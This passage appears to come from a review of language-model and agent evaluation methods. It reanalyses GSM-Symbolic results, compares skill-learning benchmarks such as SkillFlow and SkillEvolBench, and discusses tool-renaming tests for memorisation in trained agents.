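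Two further experiments changed more than the surface. In one, Mirzadeh and colleagues added steps to the questions, such as a second price cut during a phone call and a discount on large bills. With two added clauses, Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview's rose from 92.7% to 94%. In the other, GSM-NoOp, they added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on GSM-NoOp.

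Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning. They also mentioned contamination as a possible reason the models did worse on the variants than on the originals.

### Whether the falls were luck

To test for significance, Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the scores on 50 sets of variants with the score on the originals. Their test treated the original score as exact, although it came from one attempt at 100 questions. A model with a true success rate of 87% will often score anywhere from 80% to 93% on 100 questions.

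Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) redid the analysis in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), allowing for chance variation in both scores. Tested individually, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no clear difference. When they analysed several models together, they found weak evidence of a general fall in scores. On GSM-NoOp, every model's score fell significantly.

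They also disputed Mirzadeh and colleagues' view that the greater variation in scores from set to set on harder questions was a sign that matching patterns was becoming more difficult. Falling scores would produce extra variation anyway, because a score on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of three percentage points at 90% success and five at 50%.

Ivanova and colleagues' test probably missed some real falls in score because they had no results for individual questions and couldn't pair each original with its variants. For five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the published average and standard deviation on the variants are identical to the last digit. This looks like a copying error, and it affects two of the four models with significant differences.

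In reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that a model that understands a question should answer every renamed version correctly, so any variation is informative. They are right that researchers should look at what happens to the questions a model got right. But people who understand subtraction still make slips, so nobody would meet a standard that allows none.

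Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, had better data because they ran 20 of the models again. They used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × variant + *u*<sub>t</sub>

Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, "variant" is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *u*<sub>t</sub> is the easiness of template *t*. A negative *b* means the model does worse on variants than on originals of the same template. The error in *b* was estimated by resampling whole templates 2,000 times.

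When each model was tested separately, eight of the 20 had a significant fall. After Holm's correction for testing 20 models, only Phi-2's fall, from 60% to 39.7%, was still significant. Gemma-7b, which had appeared to fall from 50% to 25.6% in the original study, went from 48% to 47.7%.

The other 19 models may still have had a gap. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a fall of about five points. The models are related and answered the same questions, so their results are not independent, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be pure chance. A small general fall seems more plausible than none, though it could have occurred because the variants were harder, which would affect every model.

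### Larger numbers

The toy question suggests one such explanation. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that its template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, although the original numbers were 62 and 14, so the program could never have produced the original question. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with these ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall fall of 5.9 points, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

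Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this objection. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. They reasonably concluded that arithmetic was unlikely to explain the large falls on their hardest questions. But small differences add up over several steps. If a question takes four calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, those rates give accuracies of 95.7% and 93.4%, a gap of 2.3 points without any memorisation.

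Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants contain larger numbers overall. To measure the effect, they summed the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. The original toy question scores 5.1. A variant with 80 blocks, 45 animals, 60 rings and 300 toys in total would score 7.8. By their estimate, that increase would roughly halve Phi-2's odds of a correct answer. Once they allowed for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant falls were no longer significant.

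They also asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each question instead of doing the arithmetic themselves. Phi-2 scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants with one version of the prompt, and 66% and 63.8% with another. Neither difference was significant. Phi-2 was the only model whose original gap stayed significant after every correction, so that gap seems to have come more from trouble with arithmetic than from unfamiliar questions. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7b, Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training, though these models' drops in score were not significant after Holm's correction.

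A designer could have avoided much of this dispute by drawing the numbers from ranges centred on the original values, or by comparing two sets of seeds from the same template.

### What newer models score

The models in these analyses are old and mostly small. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, with at least five runs per question. From GSM8K to GSM-Symbolic, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.3 for GPT-5, 2.2 for o3 and 3.5 for Llama 4 Maverick. The absolute and relative falls together imply that GPT-5 and o3 scored about 96% on the variants, which leaves little room for a gap in either direction.

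Singh and colleagues also rewrote the stories while keeping the calculations, for example turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour. All 14 model settings scored significantly lower on the rewritten questions than on GSM8K, by 2.6 to 6.8 points. However, Singh and colleagues had discarded many rewrites on which three other models agreed, judging them probably too easy, and this probably explains some of the drop.

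*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tests o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini on the same 100 questions. The two stronger models largely maintained their performance when the format and wording changed, and only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when the questions included distracting material.

Irrelevant remarks like those in GSM-NoOp also seem to reduce accuracy much less than first reported. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable remarks, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. One rejected remark was that some of a player's three-point baskets had later turned out to be worth two, which plausibly changes the total. With all 945 remarks, accuracy fell by amounts similar to those in the original study.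 With only the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between zero and two points, indistinguishable from no loss.

The original drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp were far too large to be due to chance, but they may have come largely from ambiguous questions. Subtracting the small kiwis is still hard to defend, because they count towards the total whatever their size. The filter may also have kept the remarks that are easiest for language models to ignore. With only 117 questions, a loss of a few percentage points can't be ruled out.

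## Learning on some tasks and being tested on others

Comparing an agent's scores on originals and variants shows how well it handles a new surface using what it already knows. A company may also want to know whether an agent that has done a few tasks of some type gets better at the rest. To find out, researchers let the agent practise on some tasks in a family, save the skills it learns, and then use them to attempt other tasks in the same family.

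Researchers can let the agent keep revising its skills throughout the test, or freeze the skills beforehand. Suppose an agent saves the rule "reorder below ten days of cover" after its first task and fails the second, which has a threshold of seven days. If it can revise the skill, it may correct the rule and pass the other six tasks. If researchers freeze the skill after the first task, the agent might fail all seven remaining tasks.

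Continued revision therefore measures whether an agent improves from feedback as it works. A good score doesn't show that any particular version of the skill was general, because the agent kept correcting it. Frozen testing measures how well a finished skill works on new tasks, but it gives no credit to an agent that would have repaired the skill after a single failure.

### Learning throughout a family

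SkillFlow uses continued revision. The agent starts each family with no skills and attempts the tasks in order of difficulty:

1. The agent attempts the first task without skills.
2. The model receives the record of the attempt and a description of what the verifier found missing or wrong.
3. The model writes a patch that can add, replace or delete skill files.
4. The agent attempts the next task with the updated skills, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

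Zhao and colleagues empty the library before moving to the next task family. They also tell the model to leave out values and identifiers specific to one task, and to return an empty patch if it has learned nothing reusable. Without these instructions, agents might write more task-specific skills.

Each model also attempts all 166 tasks without skills. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks.

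| Model | Solved without skills | Solved with skills | Change | Skills written per family | Tasks in which it opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 118 | +14 | 1.05 | 76 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 47 | 58 | +11 | 2.5 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 92 | +10 | 2.55 | 121 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55 | 61 | +6 | 1.05 | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 101 | +4 | 1.5 | 101 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 92 | 93 | +1 | 1.5 | 111 |
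| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 94 | 0 | 2.55 | 88 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62 | 61 | −1 | 4.6 | 85 |
| Qwen-Coder-Next | 75 | 74 | −1 | 5.45 | 20 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 41 | 40 | −1 | 5.2 | 111 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 87 | 77 | −10 | 1.1 | 141 |

Opus 4.6 improved from 62.65% to 71.08%, while GPT 5.3 Codex fell by 6.02 points. Four models changed by 0.6 points, or one task, which is effectively no change. The average gain across the 11 models was three tasks, or 1.8 points.

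These figures slightly understate how much skills can help, because the agent has no skills yet when it attempts the first task in each of the 20 families. Skills could help only on the other 146 tasks. If Opus 4.6 did equally well on the first tasks both times, its 14 extra successes are a gain of 9.6 percentage points on those 146 tasks.

The last column helps to interpret the changes. Qwen-Coder-Next wrote more than five skills per family but opened one in only 20 tasks, so its score is weak evidence of whether its skills were any good. GPT 5.3 Codex opened a skill in nearly every task where it had one and still lost ten tasks, so its skills may well have done harm. Opus 4.6 opened a skill in fewer than half the tasks. Counting how many results changed in the other tasks would be useful, since most of those changes would be luck.

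The table only weakly supports Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that a few well-revised skills work better than many narrow ones. Opus 4.6 had one of the smallest libraries, but GPT 5.3 Codex's was almost as small, while Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 wrote about 2.5 skills per family and gained 10 and 11 tasks. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the number of skills and the change in score is about −0.3, which could easily be chance with so few models.

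Their observation about mistakes is more convincing. Once a model had saved an incorrect skill, it often repeated the error in later tasks. Most models could write a skill after an attempt, but they differed more in whether they could recognise and repair a bad one.

### Luck and the order of tasks

A net gain of 14 tasks can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many results changed in each direction. If Opus 4.6 solved 14 new tasks and failed none that it had solved before, luck is a very unlikely explanation. If it solved 40 new tasks and failed 26 that it had solved before, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 tasks, so luck could explain the gain.

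Learning adds another source of random variation because a model may write a good skill in one run and a bad one in the next. SkillTransferBench gives some idea of how much this matters, since Zhu and colleagues repeated the whole learning process three times. The agent's average scores in the three runs were 71.9, 73.0 and 72.1 without skills, and 76.7, 81.0 and 83.8 with skills from their best method. The learned skills helped every time, but the scores with skills varied by about seven points.

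SkillFlow's largest gain is 8.4 points. Its scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which is consistent with a single run of each model. The two benchmarks score tasks differently, so the seven points are only a rough guide, but they are enough reason to put little weight on SkillFlow's smaller differences or its ranking of models by how well they learn. Yagubyan's repeated runs, in which agents often diverged within the first two steps, are another reason for caution.

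The order of the tasks could also matter. If the first task in a stock family has no duplicate records, the agent may save a skill that adds up every row. It then has to notice and fix the error when duplicates appear. An agent that met duplicates first might include a check for them from the start, or it might fail so badly that it learned nothing useful. SkillFlow uses one order per family, so we can't tell from its results whether a model is good at learning or happened to suit that order.

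The fixed order also makes it hard to see how learning builds up. The agent has had the most practice by the eighth task, but that task is also one of the hardest. Comparing scores with and without skills at each position controls for difficulty. But skills may help more on hard tasks than on easy ones, in which case the gain would grow over the sequence even if the agent had learned everything from the first task.

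Researchers could separate these effects by running each family in several orders. With eight tasks, eight orders are enough to put every task in every position once. Doing this for all of SkillFlow would take about 1,400 attempts per model instead of 166. At the reported average cost of $0.615 per task for Opus 4.6, that is about $850, which seems affordable for a benchmark meant to measure learning.

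### Freezing the skills before the test

SkillEvolBench separates practice from testing. Each of its 30 families has three tasks for learning and three for testing:

| Stage | Task | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Canonical | The basic procedure |
| Learning | Enriched | An ability that the basic procedure lacks |
| Learning | Variant | A different surface |
| Testing | Context shift | A broader request that doesn't point to the skill |
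| Testing | Adversarial | Shortcuts that pass a shallow check |
| Testing | Composition | Other skills that the agent must combine with this one |

Lei and colleagues have the agent complete the learning tasks of five related families, then freeze its skill library. During the test, the agent can read the skills but not change them. After the test, it replays the learning tasks with the frozen library.

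If skills help when an agent replays the tasks that produced them but not when it attempts new ones, they probably contain details of those tasks rather than a general procedure. Without skills, Opus 4.6 solved 35 of the 90 learning tasks and 34 of the 90 test tasks. With skills it had written and revised after failures, it solved 44 of the learning tasks on replay but only 29 of the test tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 36 to 48 on the learning tasks and from 32 to 29 on the test tasks.

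Some of the test tasks require several skills at once, which makes them harder than a change of surface alone would. But this added difficulty can't explain why an agent does worse with skills than without them on the same tasks. Either the skills misled the agent or the drop was due to chance, which is quite possible for a difference of three or five tasks in one model.

Averages over the ten models are more reliable. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each model, except the one for raw records, which Lei and colleagues report directly.

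| What the agent could use | Average success on test tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 34.7% | – |
| Its own skills, written before any task | 32.1% | −2.6 |
| Its own skills, revised after failures | 32.1% | −2.6 |
| Its own skills, revised after every task | 35.1% | +0.4 |
| Human-written skills, never revised | 32.2% | −2.4 |
| Human-written skills, revised after failures | 34.0% | −0.7 |
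| Human-written skills, revised after every task | 35.5% | +0.8 |
| Raw records of the learning tasks | 37.6% | +2.9 |

Eight models scored lower with skills that were revised only after failures, and one scored higher. The average fell by 5.3 points on the adversarial tasks and by about one point on each of the other two types. None of the learning tasks was designed to contain traps like those in the adversarial tasks, so the agents had little reason to write warnings about them.

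Lei and colleagues deliberately made the human-written skills incomplete, which may explain the seemingly surprising results for those skills. They cover the canonical task but leave out what the agent is supposed to learn from the other two tasks, so an agent that relies on them too much may stop early.

Adding more material didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, every revision had to include a script, reference document or template. The libraries grew, but agents that wrote their own skills had an average success rate on test tasks 1.1 points below that of agents with no skills. Agents that started from human-written skills did no better or worse than agents with no skills. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one of the largest libraries, and its success rate fell from 35.6% to 27.8%.

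Average success on test tasks differed by 42.1 points between the easiest and hardest of the six areas of work, but by only 5.4 points between the memory conditions. Agents failed every composition task about communication and scheduling in all conditions. Those tasks can't distinguish a good skill from a bad one, so not all of the benchmark's 90 test tasks can measure transfer.

### Raw records and written skills

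Turning experience into a skill is worthwhile only if the skill helps the agent more than the records of that experience do. The obvious control is to give the agent the records of its earlier attempts and let it work out what is useful. This control produced opposite results on the two benchmarks.

| | SkillFlow | SkillEvolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ten, including Claude Opus 4.6 |
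| Records supplied | Full history of earlier tasks | Up to three trimmed records |
| Skills during the test | Revised after every task | Frozen |
| Success without skills or records | 62.65% | 34.7% |
| Success with records | 51.04% or 47.41% | 37.6% |
| Success with skills the agent wrote from its own experience | 71.08% | 32.1% to 35.1% |

Zhao and colleagues report two figures for their control, 51.04% in the main text and a table, and 47.41% in the appendix text. Neither corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 166, although all the other scores do. The researchers may have averaged several runs or left out some tasks, for example because the history had become too long. If they left tasks out, the comparison with 62.65% isn't quite fair. Both figures are far enough below 62.65% that the history probably lowered the score, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

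The most plausible explanation for the conflict is the amount of text the agent receives. In SkillFlow, an agent on the eighth task receives everything it did in the previous seven, and Opus 4.6 took about 17 turns per task. In SkillEvolBench, the agent gets at most three records of about 8,000 tokens each. A program keeps the first four and last eight events of each attempt, along with any errors and messages from the verifier, and removes the model's reasoning. Calling these records "raw" is slightly misleading because the program has already removed much of the clutter.

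If length is the cause, the harm in SkillFlow should be small on the second task of a family, when there is only one record, and grow with each later task. Zhao and colleagues could check this with the results they already have. Running SkillFlow with trimmed records would be a better test.

Feedback might also explain part of the difference. The model that writes SkillFlow's skills sees a description of what the verifier found wrong. If the raw history leaves out that description, the skills have an advantage unrelated to how well they are written. SkillEvolBench's trimmed records include the verifier's verdict, so the agent at least knows which attempts succeeded.

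Task similarity probably can't explain the conflict. Tasks in a SkillFlow family follow the same workflow, while the test tasks in SkillEvolBench embed the procedure in other work. Old records should therefore be more useful in SkillFlow, but the results were the opposite.

The benchmarks also disagree about how much skills help. Opus 4.6 solved 14 more tasks in SkillFlow by revising its skills after every task. When it did the same during practice in SkillEvolBench, it solved 34 of the 90 test tasks, as many as it did without skills. Task similarity probably contributes to this difference, as does freezing the skills before the test, because a mistake in a frozen skill affects every test task that uses it.

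In SkillEvolBench, models scored 2.9 points higher with raw records than with no skills, a difference of about 26 successes in 900 attempts. That is suggestive at best, because the ten models are related and all attempted the same tasks. The evidence is stronger that the written skills were no improvement on the records, since none of the six skill conditions in the table above did better on average. Anyone proposing a new way to write skills should include trimmed records as a control, because they are easy to produce and a method that can't beat them adds little.

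### Practising when the changes are announced

In SkillTransferBench, a learning agent practises on one anchor task per family for three rounds, and it can consult the family's public specification of what may change. After each round, a fresh agent tries the anchor task with the learner's skill, and the learner gets the result. Zhu and colleagues then freeze the skill and test it on the held-out tasks, again with fresh agents that can't see the practice sessions.

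In the main experiment, Qwen3.7 Plus practised and a stronger model, Qwen3.7 Max, helped it in different ways. A task's score is the percentage of its private checks that the agent passes, and a complete solution passes all of them.

| How the skill was made | Average score | 95% interval for the gain | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 72.3 | – | 32.5% |
| The stronger model practised and wrote it | 72.8 | −5.5 to 6.6 | 40.4% |
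| The agent wrote it and got advice after practising | 74.8 | −3.4 to 7.9 | 40.4% |
| SKILL-KD: comparing a stronger model's attempts with the agent's | 75.1 | −1.6 to 8.1 | 41.7% |
| Trace2Skill: merging lessons from several attempts | 76.1 | −0.5 to 9.0 | 39.1% |
| The agent wrote it and got advice every ten actions | 80.1 | 3.5 to 12.7 | 49.5% |
| The agent wrote it and got advice on unresolved questions | 80.5 | 3.5 to 13.6 | 50.8% |

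Only the last two methods clearly raised the average score. The advice came during practice, while the agent could still test it. In one task family, the agent had to find the incorrect figure in a financial report. The stronger model suggested recalculating each figure from the others, but the agent's first program flagged four figures when only one was wrong. The agent then replaced the general arithmetic with accounting relations and found the error. A fresh agent used the resulting skill on an unseen cash-flow statement and passed every check.

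This is good evidence that skills can transfer to new tasks. It doesn't show that an agent can tell from one example which details are incidental, because the specification largely identifies them. In the database-recovery family, for example, a learner reads that the encoding of the log may vary, so it knows not to rely on the encoding. An agent doing a real job may not have a list of what can vary.

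Some of the gain might come directly from the specification, since the agent can copy useful facts from it into the skill, while an agent without a skill never sees the specification. This effect is probably small, because the stronger model also read the specification when it wrote skills on its own, and those skills raised the average score by only half a point. Giving the specification to an agent with no skill would show how large the effect is.

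Even with the changes announced, the skills worked much better on the task the agent had practised. With advice every ten actions, fresh agents averaged 99% on the anchor tasks after the third round, and 63 of 66 skills led to a perfect result. On the held-out tasks, the average was 80% and only about half the solutions were complete. The held-out tasks may be harder than the anchors, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap. The gap does show that success on the practice task is a poor guide to how well a skill will transfer.

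With the best method, two of the 22 families supplied over 40% of the total gain. The average score rose from 47 to 88 on database recovery and from 41 to 79 on building web services with Flask. Scores fell slightly in six families. In a family about identifying bank transactions from unclear names, all six methods scored below the agent without a skill. That task requires judging whether two similar names refer to the same person, which may be hard to write down as a rule.

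SkillTransferBench also tests the newest models. The models in SkillFlow and SkillEvolBench date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer generations have since replaced most of them. Zhu and colleagues published their results in October 2026 and also tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on ten families. With advice every ten actions, DeepSeek gained 3.1 points (interval −4.6 to 13.0) and Kimi gained 8.2 (interval 2.5 to 15.6).

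Kimi K2.5, an older model, also appears in SkillFlow, where it gained only one task. There it had only the verifier's feedback, while in SkillTransferBench the stronger Kimi K3 advised it. The difference in results suggests that how a model learns can matter as much as which model it is, although the tasks and scoring also differ.

### One example or several

SkillLearnBench varies only the data, numbers or wording between instances of a task. A method writes a skill from one instance, and a fixed agent then uses that skill on all the instances. Across six models, four skill-learning methods averaged between 27.3% and 31.1%, far below the roughly 75% the agent reached with human-written skills. The best combination of method and model reached 38.8%, which closes about 45% of the gap between using no skill and using human-written skills.

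Zhong and colleagues found that learned skills did about as well on other instances of a task as on the one they came from. Most skills worked on some instances and failed on others. The skills therefore lacked something that every version of the task needed, and their failures were not due to memorisation of the original instance.

In SkillEvolBench, by contrast, some agents improved on the old tasks and got worse on the new ones. The changes in SkillLearnBench are much milder, and the same human-written skill has to apply to every instance. Together, the results suggest that learned skills usually still work when the data and wording change, but become less reliable when the new task needs a step or a judgement that practice didn't require.

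Zhong and colleagues tested whether more examples produce a more general skill, using the simplest method, in which a model writes the skill in one pass without testing it. On three office tasks, accuracy was 57% with skills written from one instance, 23% with skills from three and 28% with skills from five. The model apparently tried to cover everything and left out the details that made the skill useful. The experiment used one model and only 17 instances, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but there was no sign that more examples helped.

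*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* reports a more favourable result for varied experience. Its benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks for six professional roles. One experiment compared five systems that use records from either narrow or diverse experience to revise human-written skills for PDF files, spreadsheets and slides. The table shows the change in the percentage of checks passed, relative to the original skills.

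| System | Narrow: practised tasks | Narrow: held-out tasks | Diverse: practised tasks | Diverse: held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | −1.7 | +0.4 | −2.5 | +8.3 |
| Hermes | +3.6 | −1.4 | +3.7 | +18.0 |
| Memento | −12.7 | +0.1 | +3.8 | +2.0 |
| MemP | +13.9 | +2.5 | +7.3 | 0.0 |
| EvoSkill | +14.9 | −2.7 | −5.7 | −3.9 |

With narrow experience, EvoSkill gained nearly 15 points on the practised tasks and lost slightly on the others, as one would expect from memorisation. MemP shows much the same pattern. On average, narrow experience did not change scores on held-out tasks, while diverse experience raised them by 4.9 points. Most of that gain came from Hermes, and without it the average gain is 1.6 points. Diverse experience probably helps some systems a good deal, but the evidence that it helps in general is weak.

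The two benchmarks may have produced different results for extra examples because the models had different information. In SkillLearnBench's experiment, the model saw more instances but no attempts to solve them. The systems in AFTER learned from records of attempts, so they could see which mistakes recurred. Another result from Zhong and colleagues fits this explanation. When a model revised its office skills for several rounds using only its own judgement, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When it could also question a teacher who had the human-written skills, accuracy kept rising through the fourth round.

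### Transfer to other jobs and other models

AFTER also tests whether a skill learned in one role works in another. Project managers and data scientists both use PDF files, but a manager might want an executive summary while a data scientist wants the tables. Revising the PDF skill on tasks from one role improved results in that role, by 11.7 points for project managers and 6.2 for data scientists. Using the revised skill in the other role lowered results by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

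A benchmark that took its practice and test tasks from the same role would have shown only the gains. A skill can cause losses in other roles without having memorised particular files. For example, keeping only the main findings is reasonable when writing a summary but bad when extracting data. A company that shares one skill library among departments faces the same losses either way, so it should either test skills in each department or record where they apply.

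AFTER's last comparison changes the model that uses the skill. Skills based on several models' attempts led to 73.1% accuracy on held-out tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills based on a single model's attempts. Weaker models' attempts produced more useful skills than stronger models' did, possibly because they contained more mistakes to learn from. Attempts by several models may also show which steps are necessary and which are one model's habits. But combining models can increase the number of attempts as well as their variety, so a fair test of variety would keep the number the same.

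## Models known to have been trained on the tested tasks

When a score falls on a variant, researchers usually have to infer whether memorisation is the reason. They can check the method on models whose training they know. Changing the form of a task should lower the score of a model trained on the original form, but leave the score of a model that wasn't about the same. A method that fails either check is not much use for a commercial model whose training data are secret.

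We can know what a model trained on without knowing what it learned. A model trained on 300 records of online shopping may have learned to shop rather than memorised the tasks. The best experiments therefore test the same model before and after training, or look for direct signs of a shortcut in its output.

### Agents that trained with one set of tool names

Gu and colleagues, who renamed agents' tools, call their method PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation). They applied it to 16 simulated environments from the benchmarks AgentBench (six) and AgentGym (ten), including databases, household simulations and text games. Each environment has its own named actions. For example, the two actions in WebShop, a simulated online shop, are "search" and "click".

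PIPE replaces the names of actions with either synonyms or symbols. In AgentBench's version of WebShop, "search" and "click" become "query" and "select", or "z1" and "z2". The agent still gets a description of what each action does. A small program translates the new names back before they reach the environment, which runs as before. An agent that uses an old name gets an error message.

AgentLM is a family of models that trained on records of a stronger model working in AgentBench's environments. Agent-FLAN trained on similar records, in a way meant to make it less dependent on a particular format. The records come from the same environments as the test, but not necessarily from the same tasks, so the experiment tests dependence on an interface and not recall of answers. These are the WebShop scores:

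| Model | Known to have trained on such records? | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | Yes | 55.2 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | Yes | 61.2 | 4.44 | 3.08 |
| AgentLM-70b | Yes | 50.2 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 46 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | No | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.25 |

The synonyms separate the two groups very clearly, with AgentLM-14b losing 57 points and GPT-5-mini losing two. The symbol results are harder to interpret because GPT-5-mini's score also fell, by 35 points. AgentLM-14b's excess fall is 23 points with GPT-5-mini as the reference model and 63 points with GPT-3.5.

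So the symbols were not a neutral change for every model. In AgentGym's version of WebShop, which uses different synonyms, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 21.9 to about 7 with both kinds of new name. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it had seen WebShop in training, so someone with only its scores could easily have concluded, without good grounds, that it had memorised the task.

WebShop is also an extreme case. In AgentBench's five other environments, AgentLM-14b's score fell by about eight points on average, and most of that drop came from ALFWorld, a household simulation.

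### The same models before and after training

AgentLM differs from the GPT models in many ways besides its training on these records. Its developers built it on Llama 2, a 2023 model that may be bad at following unfamiliar instructions regardless of later training. The comparison doesn't include plain Llama 2, so it can't rule this out.

Gu and colleagues' other main experiment is better. They trained four models from 2025 on AgentGym's records. The table gives the percentage of 200 ALFWorld tasks that each model completed before and after training.

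| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4b | 7.5 → 30.5 | 7 → 10.5 | 5 → 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12b | 22.5 → 46 | 25 → 31.5 | 27 → 13 |
| Qwen3-8b | 46 → 51 | 47 → 36.5 | 52 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14b | 50.5 → 55 | 49 → 44 | 45 → 36 |

Before training, the new names made little difference, so they don't seem to make these tasks harder. After training, all four models improved with the original names, and none improved with symbols. Qwen3-8b gained 5 points with the original names and lost 14.5 with symbols. Someone who tested only the original names would have concluded that training had improved the model. With 200 tasks, a difference of a few points could be luck, but the pattern is similar in all four models. These results are much stronger evidence that renaming can detect dependence on an interface than AgentLM's collapse is.

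Replacing names with synonyms had a milder effect in other environments. In SciWorld, a simulation of science experiments, training raised Gemma3-12b's score by 46 points with the original names and by 21 with synonyms, so nearly half the gain remained. In AgentGym's WebShop, Qwen3-14b gained 79 points with the original names and 75 with synonyms, so most of what it learned about shopping did not depend on the original names.

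The transcripts provide more direct evidence. In one WebShop task, a trained agent tried to "click", was told to use "press" instead, and tried to "click" again. In SciWorld with synonyms, Gemma3-4b used an old name 0.15 times per task before training and 13 times after, an increase that harder tasks can't explain. Designers who rename tools should count such calls, since counting them takes almost no effort and shows what the agent was relying on.

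Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions mean when there are few actions and many training records. AgentGym has 3,930 records for WebShop's two actions and 2,120 for SciWorld's 26. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because trained agents almost never used the old names in AgentGym's weather environment, which has 19 actions and only 311 records.

### Measuring the preference for old names

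An agent that fails with new names may still understand them. To measure preference separately, Gu and colleagues gave agents both sets of names at once, with both working. They then counted how often the agent used each. Their measure, Interface Reliance, is

IR = exp( (1/*K*) Σ<sub>k</sub> log( (*o*<sub>k</sub> + *α*) / (*s*<sub>k</sub> + *α*) ) )

where *K* is the number of tasks, *o*<sub>k</sub> and *s*<sub>k</sub> are the numbers of calls to the original names and the synonyms in task *k*, and *α* is a small constant, usually 1, that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no overall preference, and higher values mean that the agent favours the original names. Gu and colleagues ran each test twice, listing the original names first in one run and the synonyms first in the other.

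Taking logarithms stops a few long tasks from dominating the result. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls in one task, all using the original names, and one call in another, using a synonym. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, while the formula gives √(21 × 0.5), or about 3.2.

On AgentBench's ALFWorld, the 14b version of AgentLM (listed there as 13b) scored 15.5, against 0.96 for GPT-3.5. AgentLM clearly prefers the original names, but its score is a poor measure of how strong that preference is, because the score also depends on the number of calls. An agent that never uses a synonym scores 5 if it makes four calls per task and 21 if it makes 20. The score depends on *α* too, and AgentLM's becomes 29.8 when *α* is 0.5 and 8.3 when it is 2. An agent that made 14 calls per task and never used a synonym would get about the same three scores. The share of calls that use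 the original names would be easier to interpret.

On WebShop, the same model's Interface Reliance was 1.00, even though its score had fallen sharply when the old names stopped working. An agent that always used whichever name came first would also get 1, because swapping the order cancels its preference. An agent that made no valid calls would get 1 too. The raw counts would show which of these happened. Without them, a value near 1 is poor evidence that an agent doesn't depend on the interface.

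Interface Reliance and the renamed scores can also help developers decide when to stop training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes through AgentLM's training records and tested it after each pass. On the database tasks, early training raised the score with the original names and lowered it with the new ones, but later passes recovered much of the loss. When they trained on SciWorld's records, the gap between the two scores remained through all eight passes. A developer who looked only at the original score might stop training when the model was especially dependent on the original names.

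### Other tests of trained agents

*AgentRM* (2025) reports a similar experiment on ALFWorld with five kinds of change to the available actions in the instructions. For two models trained on ALFWorld, the success rate fell by an average of 25.6 points (a model from AgentGym's developers) and 30.3 points (Agent-FLAN). In Gu and colleagues' test, Agent-FLAN scored zero on ALFWorld with the original names, so new names could not lower its score.

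Another design keeps a tool's familiar name and changes what the tool does. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 simple tasks about places and calculations. They trained one version on worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gets a reward for correct answers. In one test, a tool keeps its name, but its description now includes an instruction not to use it. In another, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplies by 0.1.

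These tests change the task, but they are useful alongside renaming. An agent that calls the forbidden tool has followed the name and ignored the description, whereas an agent that fails with a random name could have failed for many reasons. Both versions of the model did worse when the environment changed. The version trained on worked solutions tended to rely more on familiar names.

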